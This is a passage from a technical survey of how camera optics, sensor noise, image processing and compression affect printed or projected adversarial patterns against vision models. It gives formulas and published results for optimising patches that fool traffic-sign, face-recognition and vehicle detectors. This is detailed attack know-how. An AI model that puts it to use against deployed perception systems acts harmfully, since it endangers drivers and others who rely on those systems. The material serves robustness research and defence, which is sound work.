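# Camera noise, image processing and compression in the design of physical adversarial examples

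## How a camera turns a printed pattern into a model's input

A physical adversarial example is a printed, worn or displayed pattern that makes a computer vision model err when a camera photographs it. A lens, a sensor, an image processor and usually a compressor turn the light from the pattern into the array of numbers that the model receives. Each stage alters the pattern, so a design that works as an image file may fail when printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that some designs survive this process. They photographed printouts of altered images with a phone, and a standard classifier still got many of them wrong.

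Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish digital attacks, which edit an image's pixels after the camera has captured it, from physical attacks, which change the object or put something in front of the lens beforehand.

### Small perturbations and patches

Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ for which the perturbation $\delta$ is small and yet the label changes. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, write the search for one as a constrained optimisation:

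$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. $L_0$ counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label.

A small-norm perturbation changes every pixel slightly, usually under an $L_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues kept $\epsilon$ at or below 16 on the 0–255 scale for their photographs, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they see them at all. It is not settled why such small changes are enough to mislead a model. One possible explanation, listed by Guesmi and colleagues, is that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up if each has the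 right sign. Random noise lacks this coordination and misleads models far less often, even when it is much stronger. If this explanation is correct, a camera could defeat a small-norm perturbation by disrupting the coordination between pixel changes, without erasing them.

A patch may change freely inside a bounded area and leaves the rest of the image alone:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Most physical attacks now use patch-like textures because a perturbation under a very small $\epsilon$ tends to lose its effect in manufacture and capture, according to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey that shares its title with the Kurakin paper. The disadvantage of a patch is that people can see it.

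### The capture chain as one function

Write $s(p)$ for the light that reaches the lens from a scene containing the pattern $p$, under some particular lamp, distance and angle.

The optics, $B$, act on this light first. *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025), a camera simulator for robotics, models them as a sequence of layers in which lens distortion bends the image, vignetting darkens it towards the corners, and defocus spreads each scene point over a disc that widens as the point moves away from the focal plane. Each pixel is then a weighted sum of neighbouring scene points, which averages away the finest detail. Movement during the exposure has the same effect along the direction of motion.

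Exposure turns light into electrons. In the simulator of Chen and colleagues the charge a pixel collects is proportional to the incoming light, the exposure time $\tau$, the pixel's area $a^2$ and the sensor's quantum efficiency (the share of photons that free an electron), and inversely proportional to the square of the aperture number $N$. Most colour sensors also carry a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, $M$, so that each pixel measures one colour out of three. The expected electron count is

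$$\mu = k\,\tau\,\frac{a^2}{N^2}\; M\,B\,s(p)$$

where $k$ collects the quantum efficiency and the remaining constants.

Photons arrive at random, so the actual count $n$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. The circuitry multiplies it by a gain $g$ (the ISO setting on a camera) and adds read noise $r$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The reading $v = gn + r$ has mean $g\mu$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = g\cdot(g\mu) + \sigma^2$$

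In the Poisson-Gaussian noise model, one part of the noise variance grows with the signal and the other stays constant. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) writes this as $\lambda_{shot}x + \lambda_{read}$, with one pair of constants per camera. A converter then clips the reading to its valid range and rounds it to an integer. This step, denoted $Q$, produces the RAW image, in which two bright areas that both exceed the maximum are identical.

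The image signal processor, or ISP, turns the RAW image into a colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the usual steps:

- demosaicing, which fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure;
- denoising;
- white balance, which scales the three channels so that neutral surfaces look neutral under the lamp in use;
- colour correction, a 3×3 matrix that maps the sensor's colours to a standard colour space;
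- tone mapping, which squeezes a wide range of brightness into what a display can show.

The order of the processing steps varies between cameras, and some steps lose more information than others. In the baseline pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), colour correction and tone mapping are invertible and preserve geometric detail, so denoising and demosaicing are the main sources of distortion before compression. An ISP can also change its processing from one frame to the next. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) describes a correction for uneven lens brightness that the camera adjusts slightly for every frame. The paper also notes that most modern smartphones merge a burst of frames into one picture.

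A compressor $J_q$, typically JPEG at quality factor $q$, then rounds the picture's frequency coefficients, and many encoders store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Last, software crops and resizes the picture to the dimensions the model expects, a step written here as $S$. Put together, for a single frame:

$$x = C_\omega(p) = S\Big(J_q\big(h\big(Q(g\,n + r)\big)\big)\Big), \qquad n\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(\mu),\quad r\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

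with $h$ for the ISP and $\omega$ for everything that differs from one photograph to the next: pose, lighting, camera settings and the noise itself.

Noise enters before the image signal processor (ISP), so the grain in a finished photograph is sensor noise that demosaicing, denoising and tone mapping have already altered. *Practical Blind Image Denoising via Swin-Conv-UNet and Data Synthesis* (2022) therefore synthesises realistic grain by running a clean picture backwards through an ISP model, adding noise to the RAW values and running it forwards again. Resizing changes the noise statistics again. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) argue in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that the ISP can also destroy, introduce or amplify adversarial patterns, so the same scene may mislead a classifier with one camera but not with another.

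### Optimising for the average photograph

Nobody designing a pattern knows which $\omega$ the victim's camera will draw. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation (EOT). Earlier targeted attacks maximised the probability of the wrong label $y_t$ for one exact image. EOT maximises it on average over a distribution $T$ of simulated changes, the transformation model. With the capture chain in the place of their generic transformation, the objective is

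$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid C_\omega(p)\big) - \lambda\, d\big(C_\omega(p),\, C_\omega(p_0)\big)\Big]$$

The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible departure from the object's original appearance $p_0$. Athalye and colleagues measured the distance $d$ in LAB, a colour space that roughly matches human perception. A patch of fixed area whose colours may change freely does not need this term. At each optimisation step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the gradients.

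The method offers no guarantee outside $T$, so its realism depends entirely on the choice of $T$. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues used a transformation model with pixel values from 0 to 1 that covered some parts of the capture chain more fully than others.

| Stage | Counterpart in the transformation model |
|---|---|
| Scene light and exposure | Brightness shift of −0.15 to 0.15; brightness factor of 0.5 to 2.0 |
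| Colour of lamp, print and camera | Shift of −0.15 to 0.15 and factor of 0.7 to 1.3 for each channel |
| Lens and motion blur | None |
| Photon and read noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0 to 0.1 |
| Demosaicing, denoising, tone mapping | None |
| Compression | None |
| Size of the object in the image | Random camera distance |

Even the noise row is only a loose match, because the simulated noise is equally strong in shadows and highlights and is added to the finished picture, so demosaicing and denoising don't alter it. Athalye and colleagues called the model a "crude approximation", but it was good enough for their purpose. The classifier labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball "espresso" in 59. However, results from two objects with texture over their whole surface are weak evidence about fainter perturbations, and the experiment did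 not vary the camera model to see which omissions mattered.

A designer cannot simply add every conceivable effect. Athalye and colleagues observed that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and in the extreme case where the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no perturbation can work. Many attacks still model the camera only lightly. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition described as capture-aware, applies brightness fluctuation and sensor noise to the whole image and deliberately keeps both mild.

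### Steps that block the gradient

Attackers optimise patterns by gradient descent. A square picture 300 pixels wide holds 270,000 colour values, and one backward pass through a network shows which way to change each one. Testing each value separately would take 270,000 trials for a single step. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pattern is a product of the derivatives of all the stages between pattern and model, so if one stage has no usable derivative, the whole gradient is unusable.

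Several stages of the capture chain have derivatives that are zero or undefined. Rounding, which is also part of JPEG, has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Clipping passes the gradient within the valid range and gives zero beyond it, so overexposed pixels contribute nothing. A photon count is a random integer with no derivative with respect to the light that produced it, but when photons are plentiful, $\mu+\sqrt{\mu}\,z$ is a smooth and close substitute, where $\mu$ is the expected count and $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The modules in hardware ISPs are proprietary as well as non-differentiable, as *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out, so an outsider has no formula to differentiate.

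There are four ways to get gradients through camera stages that are hard to differentiate. The first is to approximate each stage with a smooth formula that software can differentiate. Chen and colleagues do this, with adjustable gains that they fit to a real camera, but their simulator stops at raw sensor data and contains no image signal processor (ISP). The second, the straight-through estimator, keeps the original step and replaces only its derivative. The third is a proxy network, which learns to imitate a particular ISP from pairs of inputs and outputs and provides gradients for it. The fourth is to use real photographs in the optimisation, as the traffic-sign attack RP2 did. These photographs include the effects of the camera's own processing, but Athalye and colleagues objected that the method requires taking and preparing many pictures for each pattern. *ISPCloak* (2026) names two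 recent attacks, ProjAttacker and Camera-Agnostic Patch, that include a differentiable ISP simulation.

The straight-through estimator needs a fuller definition because it recurs wherever something rounds. Let $u$ be a step whose output resembles its input, $u(x)\approx x$. The forward pass runs $u$ exactly. The backward pass treats $u$ as the identity, which amounts to

$$\nabla_x f(u(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=u(\hat{x})}$$

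Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the straight-through estimator to break defences that hid their gradients behind non-differentiable preprocessing. They generalised it as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the derivative can come from any differentiable function close to $u$. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but strictly the straight-through estimator is BPDA with the identity, as the documentation of the attack library *advertorch v0.1* (2019) states.

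When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. The gradients are slightly wrong in both cases, so the attack needs more iterations. The identity function is a suitable approximation only for processing steps that barely change the image, such as rounding or mild JPEG compression. It can't replace a whole ISP, which takes in one value per pixel and returns three on a different brightness scale.

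### Measures of success and loss

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the model errs as intended, and papers differ over what they intend. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), a test on a commercial face-recognition camera, defines it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[F(A(x_i,p))\neq F(x_i)\big]$$

where $A(x_i,p)$ is the scene with the patch in it, $F$ is the identity the camera reports and $N$ is here the number of trials. Any change of identity counts. Athalye and colleagues counted only the chosen label, a stricter measure they called adversariality. Their turtle shows how far the two can diverge: besides the 82 photographs labelled "rifle", 16 received some other wrong label, so an untargeted count would have given 98%. For the baseball the two figures are 59% and 90%.

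Object detectors return boxes with confidence scores, and researchers usually evaluate them by average precision (AP). A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a true object's box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the confidence required to keep a box lets the detector find more of the true objects (recall) but tends to reduce the share of its boxes that are correct (precision). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. An attack that hides objects lowers AP, but so does a dark or blurred photograph, so a fall in AP is weak evidence that the attack worked unless it is compared with results from photographs of a harmless pattern taken under the same conditions.

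Destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, isolates the damage that one transformation $\Phi$ does to perturbations that worked before it:

$$d = \frac{\#\{\,f(x)=y,\ f(x_{adv})\neq y,\ f(\Phi(x_{adv}))=y\,\}}{\#\{\,f(x)=y,\ f(x_{adv})\neq y\,\}}$$

with $y$ for the true label. Suppose a model labels 80 clean images correctly, 60 of their adversarial versions mislead it, and after compression it gets 45 of those 60 right again. The destruction rate is 45/60, or 75%. The measure has a blind spot: if a transformation ruins the picture so badly that the model would misread it anyway, the perturbation counts as a survivor.

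The digital-to-physical gap is an attack's success rate on digital images minus its success rate on real photographs, in percentage points. The subtraction makes sense only if both rates are measured on the same model with the same definition of success.

### Print-side and camera-side loss

Part of that gap arises before any camera is present. Wang and colleagues split the path into manufacturing, $\mathcal{M}$, and re-sampling, $\mathcal{R}$, and write the physical adversarial example as

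$$x_{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

with $c$ for the conditions in the environment. Manufacturing covers the printer's resolution and limited colours and the surface of the paper. Re-sampling covers lighting, angle, distance and the camera. The formula is better as bookkeeping than as physics, because it adds a processed perturbation to an unprocessed image, whereas a real camera processes the two together and not linearly. In the notation of the capture chain the split is $x = C_\omega(\mathcal{M}(p))$.

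Experiments seldom measure the print-side and camera-side losses separately. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, reports that a patch optimised purely digitally generally loses its effect in print, and attributes this to printing, camera and lighting together. It trains a small network to map the colours of a digital chart to those of the same chart printed and photographed, so the correction also combines all three causes. *From Pixels to Reality* avoids ink by showing its patches on a phone screen, but the screen introduces its own colour errors. The cleanest way to separate the losses is to photograph the same print with several cameras, or to pass one RAW image through several ISPs. The print-side loss is then constant, so any difference in success comes from the camera side, which is the subject from here on.

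## Exposure and sensor noise

A camera's exposure time, aperture and gain determine how strong a printed pattern's signal is at the sensor. Doubling the exposure time, or opening the aperture from f/4 to f/2.8, roughly doubles the expected electron count $\mu$. However, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* that a wide aperture keeps less of the scene in focus and a long exposure can blur whatever moves. Gain brightens the picture without adding light, and it multiplies the photon noise by the same factor as the signal.

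None of these settings changes the pattern's relative contrast. If one square of a print reflects 4% more light than its neighbour, its light produces 4% more electrons in the sensor at any exposure. But exposure changes the size of both readings. The difference between them can be lost in noise if they are too small, and it disappears if both reach the sensor's maximum.

### Auto-exposure

Most cameras choose these settings themselves. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) describes the aim of exposure algorithms as keeping pixel readings above the dark noise and below saturation. A simple algorithm scales the exposure until the average reading reaches a target $m$. A part of the pattern with luminance $L_p$ then gives the reading

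$$v_p = m\,\frac{L_p}{\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average luminance of the scene. The same poster therefore comes out brighter in front of a dark hedge than beside a sunlit wall. Many cameras weight the centre of the frame more heavily, so a large pattern near the centre also influences its own exposure.

Auto-exposure can give the model similar images of a scene under very different lighting. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a paper on attacking automated lane centring, covered 12 lighting conditions, and the camera images looked alike in all but the two darkest. The paper suggests that auto-exposure may be the reason. Images of equal brightness can still differ in quality, because once the camera can't lengthen the exposure or open the aperture any further, it can only raise the gain, which also raises the noise.

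An attacker can also target the exposure control. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes bursts of light that keep a camera readjusting, typically for one to six seconds, during which the vehicle can't detect objects. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) aims pulsed light at cameras that merge several exposures into one picture, so that the exposures don't match. Some cameras produced a brighter picture, some changed the exposure to compensate, and others lost whole frames. These attacks degrade the picture and don't need an optimised pattern, but they show how differently cameras can react to the same light.

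### Saturation

Overexposure clips readings at the converter's maximum, so two squares that would have read 105% and 109% of that maximum both read 100%. This removes the contrast between them and the gradient the optimiser needs to restore it. A straight-through estimator can pass a gradient through the clipping, but that gradient would favour changes that the photograph can't record. It makes more sense to sample many exposures, including some that leave the pattern unsaturated, and get the gradient from those.

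Clipping also biases the noise. Just below the maximum, it cuts off upward fluctuations and keeps downward ones, so the average reading is too low. Near black, the average is too high for the same reason. *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms* (2017) criticizes methods that average many noisy pictures to get a clean one because they ignore this bias.

Overexposure can make a detector fail without any attack. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector failed on heavily saturated images but still found objects in versions that preserved the highlights.

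### Brightness shifts on finished pictures

EOT attacks usually simulate these effects by randomly changing the brightness and contrast of the finished RGB image, which differs from changing the exposure in several ways.

The camera's tone curve has already made RGB values a nonlinear function of light. If the curve is roughly a power function with exponent 1/2.2, a common approximation, halving the RGB values corresponds to dividing the light by about 4.6. The brightness factors of 0.5 to 2.0 that Athalye and colleagues used then cover a generous 21-fold range of light. Subtracting a constant from every pixel doesn't simulate a change in exposure, because reducing the light shrinks the difference between two squares, while subtraction preserves it.

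Dimming a finished picture also can't recover clipped detail. A saturated area turns uniformly grey, whereas a shorter exposure would have revealed the pattern. For faint perturbations, the most important difference is that dimming the picture reduces signal and noise together, so their ratio stays the same, while in a real dark scene the ratio falls. An attack that passes every simulated brightness test can therefore still fail in low light.

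Even crude corrections can help. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches were darker than their digital originals by about 30 levels on average, on the 0–255 scale. Its simulation subtracted 30 from all three color channels and added a slight blur. A patch that had failed in print then succeeded, but the two changes were made together, so their separate effects are unknown. Simulation was less successful in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), where a simple digital imitation of printed patches performed about as well as the digital patches, which did not match the real-world results.

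A camera simulator by Chen and colleagues, from outside the attack literature, gives some indication of how much modelling exposure matters. They measured how closely rendered images matched their targets using PSNR, which rises as pixel error falls. Removing the exposure components lowered PSNR from 8.5 to 5.0 dB in one simulated scene and from 9.5 to 8.4 dB in one real scene. Removing defocus changed no score by more than 0.2 dB.

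### The Poisson-Gaussian model

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean $\mu$. A gain of $g$ multiplies that variance by $g^2$, and independent read noise adds $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sensor reading is therefore $a\,s+b$, where $s=g\mu$ is the expected signal, $a=g$ and $b=\sigma^2$.

Bähler, El Helou and colleagues derive the same result in *PoGaIN* in the form $x/a+b^2$, where their $a$ is the reciprocal of the gain and their $b$ is a standard deviation. When photon noise dominates, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $\sqrt{\mu}$, so four times the light doubles the ratio.

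To use the model inside EOT, the attacker can replace the Poisson count with its smooth Gaussian substitute. With read noise included, the simulated reading is

$$\tilde v = g\mu+\sqrt{g^2\mu+\sigma^2}\;z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

followed by clipping. The randomness now sits in $z$, which doesn't depend on the pattern, and the derivative within the valid range is

$$\frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial\mu}=g+\frac{g^2 z}{2\sqrt{g^2\mu+\sigma^2}}$$

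The second term averages to zero, so the mean gradient over many draws is $g$. The attacker converts the pattern to linear light, scales it to electrons, draws a fresh $z$ for every pixel and sends the result through a simulated ISP. When a pixel collects only a few electrons, the Gaussian fits poorly and can give negative counts, so a true Poisson draw with the straight-through derivative $g$ is better.

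A transformation model should draw the noise constants jointly. Wei and colleagues measured them at several ISO settings and found that the logarithm of the read noise lay near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the gain. Their simulator therefore draws the gain first and then a read noise near that line. Drawing the two separately will include combinations that no camera produces.

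Their work also shows when two terms are enough. A Gaussian with signal-dependent variance describes daylight and moderately low light well, they write, but not extreme darkness. They trained denoising networks on several kinds of synthetic noise and tested them on real photographs from a Sony camera. In the darkest group, which had the largest exposure ratio (300), results improved as the noise model gained detail:

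| Noise model used for training | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise only | 30.99 |
| plus Gaussian approximation of photon noise | 31.87 |
| with true Poisson photon noise instead | 33.37 |
| with long-tailed read noise instead of Gaussian | 35.69 |
| plus row noise | 36.01 |
| plus rounding noise | 36.30 |
| Real pairs of noisy and clean photographs | 36.29 |

Row noise shifts all pixels in a row by the same random amount and appears as faint horizontal stripes. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) still models noise as a combination of photon, read, banding and rounding noise. The two-term model is probably sufficient for a poster in daylight, but it likely underestimates the noise for a patch at night.

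### A worked example

Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 electrons and the read noise is 3 electrons. The total noise is $\sqrt{1000+9}\approx 31.8$ electrons, or 3.2% of the signal. A pattern with 4% contrast changes the count by 40 electrons, about 1.3 times the noise. If the pattern has the same sign over 100 pixels and the noise is independent between them, averaging improves this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{100}=10$. With 25 times less light, the pixel collects 40 electrons and the total noise is $\sqrt{40+9}=7$ electrons, so the same pattern changes the count by 1.6 electrons, about 0.23 times the noise before averaging.

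| Electrons per pixel | Noise (electrons) | Noise (% of signal) | 4% contrast ÷ noise, one pixel | Over 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 3.2% | 1.3 | 13 |
| 40 | 7.0 | 17.5% | 0.23 | 2.3 |

In the dark case, a single pixel contains almost no information about the pattern, but a uniform block of 100 pixels is still barely visible above the noise. This favours patches with large areas of one colour over fine-grained perturbations. Averaging over a 10×10 block reduces row noise by a factor of only $\sqrt{10}$, compared with 10 for independent pixel noise, because the ten pixels in each row share the same error.

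With the same power curve, and white at 4,000 electrons, a contrast of 4% amounts to only about 2.5 levels in a mid-grey area. Kurakin and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 16 levels, which corresponds to about 28% more light at that grey. For a single pixel, the ratio of perturbation to noise is then 8.7 with 1,000 electrons and 1.6 with 40. Photon noise alone is therefore unlikely to hide such a perturbation if the printer reproduces it faithfully.

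### Fixed Gaussian noise in EOT

Most attacks use a simpler noise term. In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) optimised altered stop signs under four simulated changes. One of these, the "photographing transformation", consists of Gaussian noise added to the digital image. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) also lists dimming and Gaussian noise among its transformations.

Real sensor noise varies with brightness, so simulating it at one fixed level causes some error, but less within a photograph than between photographs. A tone curve with exponent 1/2.2 is close to a square root, which makes photon noise nearly uniform across a picture. In the worked example, before any denoising, a grey area with 1,000 electrons has noise of about 2.0 levels on the 0–255 scale, and a shadow with 40 electrons in the same picture has about 2.5. If the whole scene gets 25 times less light and the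 camera restores the brightness with gain, noise in the same grey area rises to about 11 levels.

A fixed variance does not capture the rise in noise in low light. Athalye and colleagues varied the noise strength up to about 25 levels, a range that covers both bright and dim scenes, but they drew it independently of the brightness, so their model did not tie low light to heavy noise. A designer with limited resources could improve on this with little extra work by choosing one light level per draw and deriving the noise from it.

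Xue and colleagues printed their signs on A3 photographic paper and photographed them with a Nikon D3000 from 45 positions, one to five metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the detector recognised the clean sign but missed or mislabelled the altered one. One sign succeeded in 80.00% of cases outdoors and 57.78% indoors. They blamed the darker indoor light, in which the camera couldn't capture the sign's tiny perturbations. That is plausible, but they did not measure the noise, and indoor scenes can differ in more than the amount of light. Another sign succeeded more often indoors (73.33%) than outdoors (60.00%). They had used a small setting for the simulated illumination changes when designing that sign, which they say suited it to dark conditions. The range of simulated light may therefore have mattered at least as much as the noise term.

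### Why random noise rarely cancels a perturbation

A linear model shows why a perturbation can survive noise that is stronger than itself in every pixel. Let the score for the wrong label, minus the score for the right one, be $w\cdot x$ plus a constant. An optimised perturbation changes each of the $d$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, so every contribution is positive and the score rises by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{tot}$ pushes some contributions up and others down. It shifts the score by zero on average, with standard deviation $\sigma_{tot}\|w\|_2$. The ratio of the two is

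$$\frac{\epsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\sigma_{tot}\,\|w\|_2}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma_{tot}}$$

with equality when all weights are equally large. A colour picture of 224×224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ and $\sqrt d\approx 388$. Even if the noise is ten times stronger than the perturbation, the perturbation can still move the score up to 39 times as far as the noise typically does.

Whether a perturbation survives noise depends on its margin past the decision boundary, which the ratio of shifts does not measure. If the perturbed image lies past the boundary by a score of $M$, noise moves it back across with probability $\Phi\big(-M/(\sigma_{tot}\|w\|_2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A perturbation that stops exactly on the boundary has $M=0$ and fails half the time. Attacks that minimise the size of the change are therefore fragile, because they stop close to the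 boundary. Adding noise to the EOT loop helps mainly by forcing a larger margin.

Published results support the square-root rule under certain conditions. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with $d=2500$ tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than the smallest adversarial change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the theory to nonlinear models in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the decision boundary is flat enough, the smallest change within a random $m$-dimensional subspace that alters the classifier's output is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest such change overall, or $\sqrt d$ times for a single random direction. In tests on four networks, with $m/d$ as low as 1/100, the average result was within 10% of the prediction.

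Camera noise resembles a single random direction, $m=1$, and there is less evidence for that case. The flatness condition becomes stricter as $m/d$ shrinks, and Fawzi and colleagues give $m=10^{-3}d$ as an example where their curvature estimates satisfied it. The theorem also has to hold at the adversarial image, where noise would have to restore the correct label. If the wrong label occupies only a thin, strongly curved pocket there, modest noise may be enough. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) offers some evidence against thin pockets. One of its two-dimensional slices through image space shows an adversarial image and an ordinary test error in the same connected region, but a few slices can't show that this holds for every model.

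The argument also weakens when the object is small in the picture. The perturbation then gathers its effect from a few pixels, while noise enters from the whole frame. With equal weights everywhere, a pattern that covers a fraction $q$ of the frame reaches a ratio of only $q\,\epsilon\sqrt d/\sigma_{tot}$. Low light lowers $\epsilon/\sigma_{tot}$ as well. For the 4% pattern of the worked example, the upper limits are:

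| Electrons per pixel | Pattern fills 224×224 pixels | Pattern covers 20×20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 490 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 89 | 0.7 |

Noise overwhelms the pattern only in the last case, where the pattern is both small and dark. A detector that ignores everything outside the object would do better, with limits of 44 and 8 for the small pattern. These figures account only for sensor noise. A camera's denoiser can't reliably distinguish a faint pattern from noise and may remove both.

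### GhostImage

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, built one of the more explicit models of exposure in an attack. They used a projector aimed at the camera from the side instead of a print. Some of its light bounces between the lens elements and appears elsewhere in the picture as a "ghost", which the attacker places over a traffic sign or an empty background. Their model of the channel from projector to camera is

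$$y=\gamma(I)\left(\rho\, I\, H_c\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}+x\right),\qquad \gamma(I)=\frac{I_{env}}{I+I_{env}}$$

where $\delta$ is the projected colour, $x$ the unattacked picture, $I$ the projector's illuminance at the camera, $I_{env}$ the ambient illuminance and $\rho$ a fitted constant. The matrix $H_c$ corrects colour and comes from a least-squares fit to 100 pairs of projected and photographed colours. The dimming ratio $\gamma$ represents auto-exposure. With the indoor values they list, 400 lux from the projector and 300 lux of ambient light, $\gamma$ is 0.43, so the real sign drops to less than half its former brightness. Because $\gamma$ multiplies both terms, it doesn't change the ratio of ghost to sign; in this model only a stronger projector does that.

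Man and colleagues observed that pixel values inside a ghost roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. They optimised the mean colour of each block of the pattern, kept the variance fixed and averaged the classifier's outputs over random draws, much as EOT does. They did not model blur.

Their first attack used neither the colour and exposure model nor the classifier. They shrank a picture of the target sign to the resolution that the ghost allowed and projected it either onto a blank background (creation) or over another sign (alteration). The attack succeeded if the classifier returned the chosen label.

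| Distance | Resolution | Creation, digital | Creation, camera | Alteration, digital | Alteration, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32×32 | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 16×16 | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 8×8 | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 4×4 | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 2×2 | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

At one metre the digital-to-physical gap is 57 points for creation and 62 for alteration. Optimised patterns did much better. Creation succeeded in 100% of emulated trials at every distance, and its success rate with the real camera declined only slightly as the distance grew. Man and colleagues introduced the channel model and full access to the classifier together, so the improvement doesn't show how much the channel model helped. The close match between emulated and real results is better evidence that the channel model captured what mattered. Sensor noise also had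 little effect on the patterns, because each coloured block covers many camera pixels and the noise averages out.

Ambient light limited the attack outdoors. At four metres, alteration succeeded in 0% of trials at noon (40,000 lux), 51% at dusk (4,000 lux) and 42.9% at night (30 lux). These trials used a channel model fitted indoors and not retrained. On a second camera, again without retraining, creation succeeded 75% of the time at one metre and 12.5% at four. The researchers could not switch on auto-exposure on this camera, but it also had a simpler lens and a lower ghost resolution, so the effect of auto-exposure remains unknown.

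### Recent tests in low light

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 measure how well physical patterns work in low light, and even fewer use a physical noise model. *R-PGA* (2026) is the most informative. It compares six car camouflage patterns on a 1:24 scale model, using the YOLOv3 detector and about 1,200 photographs per method. The table gives average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

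| Pattern | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered car | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| DTA | 0.787 | 0.804 | 0.907 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 |
| GCAC | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 |
| R-PGA | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 |

Every pattern was weakest in low light. The detector found the unaltered car equally well in all three lighting conditions, so the patterns themselves had become less effective. The loss varied widely, from GCAC, which had been one of the strongest attacks and now had almost no effect, to R-PGA, which kept most of its effect. Strong light also weakened five of the six patterns. Sensor noise can't explain this, because noise is lower relative to the signal in brighter light. Colour shifts, reflections and clipping are possible causes.

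*SwitchPatch* (2025) tested a patch whose effect changes under coloured light from a flashlight. The patch worked best at twilight, because the sun overwhelmed the flashlight by day and the patch was hard to see at night. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that most pixel values change between consecutive photographs of the same fixed scene. It gives this as a possible reason that digital patches fail in practice, but by the linear argument such fluctuations should do little harm to a large, well-lit patch.

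Related work does use physical noise models. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) adds Poisson and Gaussian noise to RAW images, but it attacks software that brightens dark images. *ISPCloak* adds sensor noise to AI-generated images and passes them through an ISP so that deepfake detectors classify them as photographs. Neither optimises a printed pattern to survive the noise. *AdvScene* (2026) lists lighting and sensing noise among the central difficulties of physical attacks and says that evaluation "remains limited".

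## Blur, motion and distance

Defocus, movement during the exposure and the size of the sensor's pixels all average neighbouring parts of a pattern, and the same mathematics describes all three. Large areas of one colour stay almost unchanged, while fine detail fades towards a uniform grey.

### Blur as a filter

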